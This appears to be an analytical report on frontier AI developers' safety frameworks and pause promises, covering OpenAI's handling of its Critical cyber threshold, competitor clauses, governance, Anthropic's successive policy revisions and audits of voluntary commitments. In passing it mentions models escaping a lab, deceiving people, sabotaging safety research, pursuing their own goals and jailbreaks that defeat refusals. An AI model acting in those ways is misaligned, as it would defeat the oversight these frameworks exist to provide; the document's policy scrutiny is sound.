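A company can't halt training at a threshold unless it tests the model during training. OpenAI promises to test every covered model before deployment, but it tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release. It then checks later versions, after each round of additional training, for any large gain in ability. A company on such a schedule may not learn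 that a model has crossed a threshold until most of the training is over.

Google DeepMind allows for some delay by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If it decides that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test that triggered the alert was too easy. But a company under pressure could do the same for worse reasons, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

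OpenAI first had to apply a Critical threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra soon afterwards and published a *Safety overview* with it.

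If the promise to "halt further development" covers all work on the model, OpenAI fell short, because some training and testing continued. If it applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, OpenAI could argue that it had already done so when it announced the stricter controls. The framework leaves the interpretation to OpenAI, so rivals who had relied on the stricter reading would have been mistaken about what OpenAI would do.

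### Competitor clauses

Either the threshold or the safeguards in a company's promise can depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds mostly don't. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares what a novice could do with the model's help to what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A competitor's release of a dangerous model therefore doesn't change either baseline.

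Meta asks instead whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If Meta counts competitors' models among the means an attacker already has, its promise to stop may never apply, because once a competitor has released a model that makes the attack possible, Meta's own model no longer enables it uniquely.

Under its competitor clause, OpenAI "could adjust" the level of safeguards it requires of itself if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to prove it. The clause could shorten a halt, although OpenAI doesn't mention halts in it. A Critical halt lasts until OpenAI has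 specified safeguards that meet its standard, and the clause allows OpenAI to lower that standard.

The need for confirmation gives rivals some protection, since a rumour of a secret training run wouldn't be enough for OpenAI to relax its safeguards. The public acknowledgement also helps by warning them that the promise has changed. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 percent. Most people OpenAI turned away could go to the competitor, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 70 percent would add little risk, and this would be easier to argue if the competitor's safeguards were even weaker.

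OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The clause's conditions do not apply to that judgment.

Google DeepMind makes similar allowances. When deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. If they are, it thinks its own would probably add little risk. It may also treat its security as adequate if it is at least as strong as that of other models with similar capabilities. Google DeepMind only has to match the less careful developer, whereas OpenAI has to be more careful than that developer. If two companies both followed Google DeepMind's rule, each could satisfy it by matching the other's security,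 however weak that was.

Google DeepMind also writes that adopting certain safeguards would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is partly true, because guarding one set of weights does less good if thieves can steal an equivalent set elsewhere. But in a document meant to commit the company, it also reads as a warning that Google DeepMind may not adopt the safeguards alone. The framework's strongest security level is for a model that could do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, and Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must adopt that level.

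The reasoning behind competitor clauses fits misuse better than loss of control. A terrorist can turn to another model if one refuses to help, but a model that escapes from OpenAI is an additional danger even if a competitor's model has already escaped. Google DeepMind partly recognises this difference. It doesn't list competitors' models among the factors to consider before releasing a model that has reached a critical level in AI research, but it keeps the matching rule for that model's security.

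Neither company had dropped these provisions by the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind still listed the April version of its framework as the latest in July, and OpenAI was still judging Astra against its April 2025 framework in September. OpenAI has since made its dependence on others more explicit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes "pacing the frontier" as a joint job for frontier labs, combined with government interventions that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

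### Who decides, and who can change the text

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them, and OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the person who would have to order a halt can also approve changes to the conditions for one.

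Google DeepMind says less about who is in charge. It leaves approving releases to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify, and has "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. One outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the April 2026 update an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin. It also noted that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

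METR found that all twelve policies in its comparison had provisions for accountability and updates. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, but neither promises to give notice or get anyone else's agreement before weakening a commitment.

Companies have good reason to keep these texts revisable, since they write thresholds before anyone knows quite what the next models will be able to do. OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category of its own in 2025, and Google DeepMind raised its recommended security against insiders and criminal groups in 2026. But revision can also remove a promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer covers persuasion, and it moved nuclear and radiological threats into a research category, where the promise to halt doesn't apply.

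The timing of a revision matters too. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It announced that it would revise the framework on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Rivals therefore learned that the rules would soon change just when those rules first applied to a real model.

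The new rules may well be stricter. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release.

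Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, training continues unless the company finds that a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI instead required a safety case for every run, training would continue only when someone had made that case. This would also give the company a basis for acting in Karnofsky's grey zone, where the evidence of danger is unclear. How much rivals could rely on the rule would still depend on who judged the safety case. Under OpenAI's present arrangements, the chief executive would judge it, and the board could reverse the decision.

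## A case history: Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it rewrote its RSP, six months before OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own framework. Anthropic publishes each version of the RSP with a log of changes, so outsiders can trace the promise from its first wording to its removal.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
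| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer test interval; broader competitor clause; first threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; two thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of attacker for its security to withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
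| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say for Anthropic's trustees over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research |

### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

Anthropic (2023) introduced version 1.0 as a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. The same sentence said that the framework would "evolve over time", so people who later disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its commitment could cite different parts of it.

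Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Competitors' actions could excuse it from pausing only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

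In version 2.0 Anthropic kept its promise to pause but changed much of the policy around it. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of updates that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. It stopped requiring a sixfold margin of scale between the models it tested and the danger threshold, because its methods couldn't estimate the margin reliably. It also decided that a model that reached its original threshold for surviving and copying itself without human help would no longer need ASL-3 safeguards, only further tests and faster preparation.

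Anthropic also broadened the emergency exception into a competitor clause. It could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would try to persuade the US government to act. Ordinary competition could trigger this clause, whereas the original exception required something close to a bad actor.

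In version 2.1 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons, and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also withdrew a smaller promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. Under the old wording, it would have needed to define its tests for ASL-4 by then.

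Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. The only substantive change was to a footnote about which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement, meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

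Anthropic justified this by arguing that the weapons threat at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether it could have met the old one. Because Anthropic had promised to pause only if its safeguards were inadequate, changing what counted as adequate also changed when it would have to pause.

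### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), released nine months later, no longer contained that language.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

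That argument was just as good in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, but the prospect of help from others had since faded. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected to use evidence from each important threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act too. But its capability tests had been too ambiguous to make a strong public case, and governments had moved slowly. Policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

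Anthropic also argued that no company could achieve the later safeguards by itself. It cited RAND's highest security level, SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. By itself, this is a poor reason to withdraw a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for cases where a safeguard is missing. In Karnofsky's worked example, a developer that can't protect a model's weights should not finish the model. The lack of achievable safeguards supports withdrawing the promise only if a unilateral pause would also do more harm than good, so this argument depends on the one about collective action.

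Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI reports a related justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic did not regard the old policy as a failure. It credits the policy with prompting it to build better classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. It says ASL-3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also points to laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require such frameworks.

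The spread of frameworks is easy to confirm, but it is harder to say how much of it Anthropic's example caused. But none of the achievements is a pause, and they match the goals Karnofsky gave for these policies much better than they match the promise in the opening lines of version 2.2.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and keep a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It moved stronger measures, such as security at about RAND's SL4 level, to its recommendations for the industry.

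What remains of the promise to pause is in Appendix A, where Anthropic describes three situations involving competitors:

| Scenario | When it applies | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
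| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | No, but it will make a significant effort to match the safeguard |

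The delays in the first two rows cover both development and deployment. They apply only to highly capable models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 rate. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, Karnofsky's original example, wouldn't qualify unless it could also speed up AI progress that much. GovAI notes it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain even the ASL-3 protections it still promises.

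Suppose two competitors are close to building highly capable models, and one is careful and the other careless. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and can't show that all its competitors have contained the risk, so neither delay applies. A stop would be most useful in this situation, which may also be the usual one in a close race.

In the games described earlier, a company that pauses alone gets 0. Anthropic promises to delay only when it can avoid that outcome, either because it is far enough ahead to spare the time or because its competitors have already adopted the same safeguards. That makes Appendix A easier to believe than the old promise. But if every developer copied it, and they were all close together with inadequate safeguards, none of them would have to delay, because none would have a clear lead or good safeguards for the others to match.

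Even a clear lead may not give Anthropic enough time to build its safeguards. If it were six months ahead and needed a year, its pause commitment would end before the safeguards were ready.

GovAI describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. One careless competitor could release Anthropic from its promise under either policy, but the two differ when Anthropic doesn't know what competitors are doing. Previously, it had to keep its safeguards until it learned of a careless competitor. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that competitors are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell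 whether one of the policy's scenarios applies.

The policy also has a procedure for continuing when the danger is high. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by the risk that competitors pose anyway, it must explain this comparison with competitors in its risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must both approve the report. Such a report would at least be candid, but GovAI doubts that it would get as much attention as a pause would have, and thinks a pause might have pushed others to tackle the collective action problem.

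### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause outside these scenarios. In April 2026, Anthropic answered in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the appendix did not prevent it from doing so, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. It said this had always been true. Anthropic did delay training its latest model by at least six weeks in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). But any company is free to pause, so competitors deciding whether to stop learn little from Anthropic saying that it might.

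Two of the later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed who can check on the company. Version 3.2 tightened oversight by letting the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced internal access. Anthropic had previously shared fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it promised them to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest of the cleared staff. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

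Anthropic also kept adjusting the AI research threshold, which determines when a model counts as highly capable and therefore when Appendix A can apply. Under version 3.1, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

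Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared actual progress with the progress it would expect without AI's help. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady, that counted as a doubling and met the threshold. Version 3.4 excluded this case. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace may just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

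Anthropic then declared that it had met even this narrower threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company says it drew this conclusion from how fast it is progressing overall and what it expects later models to do, not from the behaviour of the models it already has. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

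Under the current policy, this commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and comprehensive logs of its AI development. It commits Anthropic to a delay only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all those close behind have contained the risk. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

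### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics disagree about how binding Anthropic's commitment was. GovAI reports that some accuse the company of having made it look more binding than it was, which would mean Anthropic misled people. Others think that the commitment was binding, in which case Anthropic went back on its word, and that the company now plays down how much it promised.

Karnofsky says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from pause commitments that he describes as "implied" and "unilateral", but he doesn't consider this the loss of a core goal. "Implied" is only partly accurate, because Anthropic expressly promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers had to infer only that it would stop if it lacked those safeguards, and it is hard to see what else the promise could have meant.

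The best argument in Anthropic's defense is that the old policy already contained a competitor clause. GovAI points out that this clause, though it was in a footnote, made all the commitments conditional in principle. Anyone who read version 2.0 closely could have known that Anthropic might lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor. Anthropic had also said from the first version that the policy would change.

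But Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause, so it never had to show that a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Its own account also supports the critics. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits an unconditional promise and leaves out the clause that defenders rely on.

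Whether withdrawing the commitment broke a promise depends partly on what one thinks a revisable policy can promise. In a narrow sense it did not, since Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the text, and no one has shown that it trained or released a model in breach of the commitment while it was in force. But people had relied on the commitment when judging what Anthropic would do at future thresholds, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching them. GovAI says that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. That criticism seems fair even if one accepts every reason for the change.

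### Was the pledge empty, or was Anthropic honest?

The ASL-3 safeguards are good evidence that the pledge changed what Anthropic did, and so wasn't completely empty. Anthropic activated them as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that its models had reached the weapons threshold. It says it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy. This evidence comes from Anthropic, and the company might have built similar classifiers anyway, but the policy specified the safeguards in advance and they were in place when Anthropic decided it needed them.

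Anthropic also describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so the episode shows only that the pledge worked when it was fairly easy to keep. If Anthropic had paused at a higher level, it could have lost its position among the leading companies. Even before the revision, GovAI thought an actual pause was unlikely.

Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explained how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement. The timing looks less damaging given that Anthropic had already promised to write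 reports on the risk of sabotage for its newest models without waiting for them to reach the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement.

The timing is poor evidence for either reading because it fits both. A company that never meant to keep a promise would withdraw it before it fell due. So would an honest company that had realised it couldn't keep it, and Anthropic wrote openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. Anthropic's later actions are more informative.

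If GovAI is right about incentives, Anthropic would be readier to admit to crossing a threshold once the admission no longer threatened it with a pause. In November 2026 it did admit to crossing one, based on forecasts, which fits the honest reading well. A sceptic can reply that the admission was easy to make because it did not automatically trigger a delay. The admission also appeared in a document for investors, where the law penalises misleading omissions, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages two days later. The episode may therefore be better evidence for legally required disclosure than for voluntary policies.

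Anthropic's statements since the revision consistently indicate that it won't slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the company's first filing for its listing, concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but won't slow the frontier unless the whole industry does. It adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If so, Anthropic has more to gain from continuing alone than it did in 2023, and a promise to give up that gain would now be worth less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) allows that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

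Anthropic's current requests to governments are better support for the honest reading. GovAI had objected that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and slow the whole frontier. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is very close to the promise Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, except that it would bind every developer and a government would enforce it.

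Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is still a kind of if-then statement, but its threshold is a change of mind inside the company, which no outsider could test for.

The pledge seems to have got real safeguards built on time, so calling all of it empty is too harsh. As a promise to halt at the higher thresholds, it was probably never worth much, and Anthropic was more honest about that in 2026 than it had been before. Whether the pledge was empty makes little difference to a competitor or a government, because anyone who had planned around Anthropic pausing at its next threshold would have been wrong either way.

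### What one case can establish

Anthropic's case shows that a prominent written promise to pause may not stay in force until it is needed, even when the company that made it takes the danger seriously. Anthropic was better placed than most companies to keep such a promise. It was the first to publish such a policy, it had trustees with a formal role in overseeing the policy, and it says it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. A company with fewer of these advantages would probably find the same promise harder to keep.

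That inference is uncertain, because Anthropic had promised more than most of its competitors, and a company that promises less may have less reason to retreat. A commitment to withhold one model from customers for a few weeks could easily outlast a commitment to stop training.

The case also does not show what Anthropic would have done if it had reached a higher threshold under the old policy without adequate safeguards. That never happened, as far as anyone outside the company knows. Anthropic might have paused, invoked its competitor clause or rewritten the policy in a hurry.

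The case does show how a company can weaken a promise without breaking it. Anthropic raised some thresholds, narrowed the list of attackers its safeguards had to stop, broadened the exception for competitors, and finally turned the most expensive commitments into recommendations. It had a plausible reason for each change. It published five versions in under five months in 2026, and its rules let it announce a new version on the day that version takes effect. A competitor that paused because of Anthropic's promise could therefore find without warning that the promise had changed.

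## Track records: whether voluntary pledges are kept

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it, so its case is poor evidence of whether companies keep the promises they don't withdraw. Most of the evidence on that question concerns less demanding promises, such as testing models and publishing the results. A company that breaks those will probably not keep a more demanding one, but even a company that keeps them might refuse to pause, because it would lose much more by pausing.

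### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. None promised to pause anything, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor what they did.

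In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

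For each indicator, the researchers searched what the company had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. The company got a point if its documents contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3 percent). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection AI's score supports their doubt about timing, since it signed in July but scored only 36.7 percent. The other six July signatories took the top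 six places, and all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments.

The lowest average was for weight security, which in Karnofsky's example is a condition for finishing a model at all. Wang and colleagues report that average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because they give Palantir, a data analytics company, zero in one and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points.

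Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

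The scores measure disclosure, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose anything. The 53 percent average therefore doesn't mean that they broke nearly half of their promises. A company may guard its weights carefully without publishing anything about it, sometimes for good security reasons, or it may publish an impressive policy and ignore it. The scores also don't show how much of what the companies did was because of the commitments.

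But disclosure itself matters for a credible stop, because if rivals can't see that a company has kept its promises, they have no more reason to pause than if it had broken them.

### Gradings of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard.

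The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic got the highest, 34 percent, for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause. Cohere got the lowest, 8 percent. The scores look very low partly because they are measured against a standard that older industries took decades to reach and that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A fairer comparison is with what competitors had already written. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 51 percent, so most companies had left out promises that at least one competitor considered practical.

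Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for wording that leaves a company free to do nothing. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. But a good score would not have guaranteed a good policy, since a company could get credit for a threshold that was far too high.

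The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, grades companies on both their policies and their conduct. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table compares these grades with SaferAI's scores for the five companies that both organizations assessed and that have published frameworks.

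| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework, 2025 | Index grade for the framework, 2026 | Index grade overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two gradings agree on which companies lead, but neither helps much in predicting whether they would pause. Anthropic's framework got the index's best grade about four months after the company removed its unconditional promise to pause. It earned the grade for other features, such as detailed definitions and outside review. The same expert panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and one panelist wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities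 grow* (2026) treats the finding as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, writing that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That seems too strong for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks still require safeguards before release, though each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

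### Late and missing safety reports

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight Seoul signatories as having failed to honour their commitment because they had not published the safety frameworks they promised. The eight include all three Chinese signatories the paper identifies.

Companies have also released models without the usual safety report, known as a system card or model card. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in late March 2025. Fortune (2025) described this as going back on promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Google called the launch a preview and planned to publish a fuller technical report with the final version. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security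 Institute and other outside testers had tested the model.

Google may well have done the testing on time and been late only with the report. But anyone relying on the promise had to take Google's word for that while the public was already using the model. A company can also delay its report without admitting that it has broken a promise by calling the launch a preview.

xAI has a weaker defence. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, and did not answer when Fortune asked whether a report existed. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it had also promised in its own framework to share evaluation results. They add that an earlier draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published the final framework the month after the release, without those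 thresholds.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require these protections only if a model could also work by itself over long periods, and that this one couldn't.

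OpenAI had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. It may have been right about the model. But it published its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model, so nobody outside could have known beforehand that the rule was narrower than it looked. Six months later, when it had to decide what to do about Astra, OpenAI likewise interpreted "halt further development" for itself.

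The Midas Project made a simpler complaint in September. OpenAI had promised, in the framework it published to comply with Californian law, to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and Astra without giving tiers for any of the four. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project noted that this framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

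SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A few weeks' lead with a frontier model is probably worth far more than that, so the fine is unlikely to deter a breach even if detection is certain.

A state has other legal tools, however, and can take a company to court, while watchdogs and journalists can only embarrass it. California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The allegations are unproven.

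### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders noticed the missing reports because the models were already public. If a company breaks a rule about its internal work, outsiders may never find out unless it tells them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed four lapses, including the tests it had finished three days late.

In another lapse, Anthropic tested whether models could act autonomously using tasks it thought were better than those named in its policy, without first changing the policy. In one area, its tests were also not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required.

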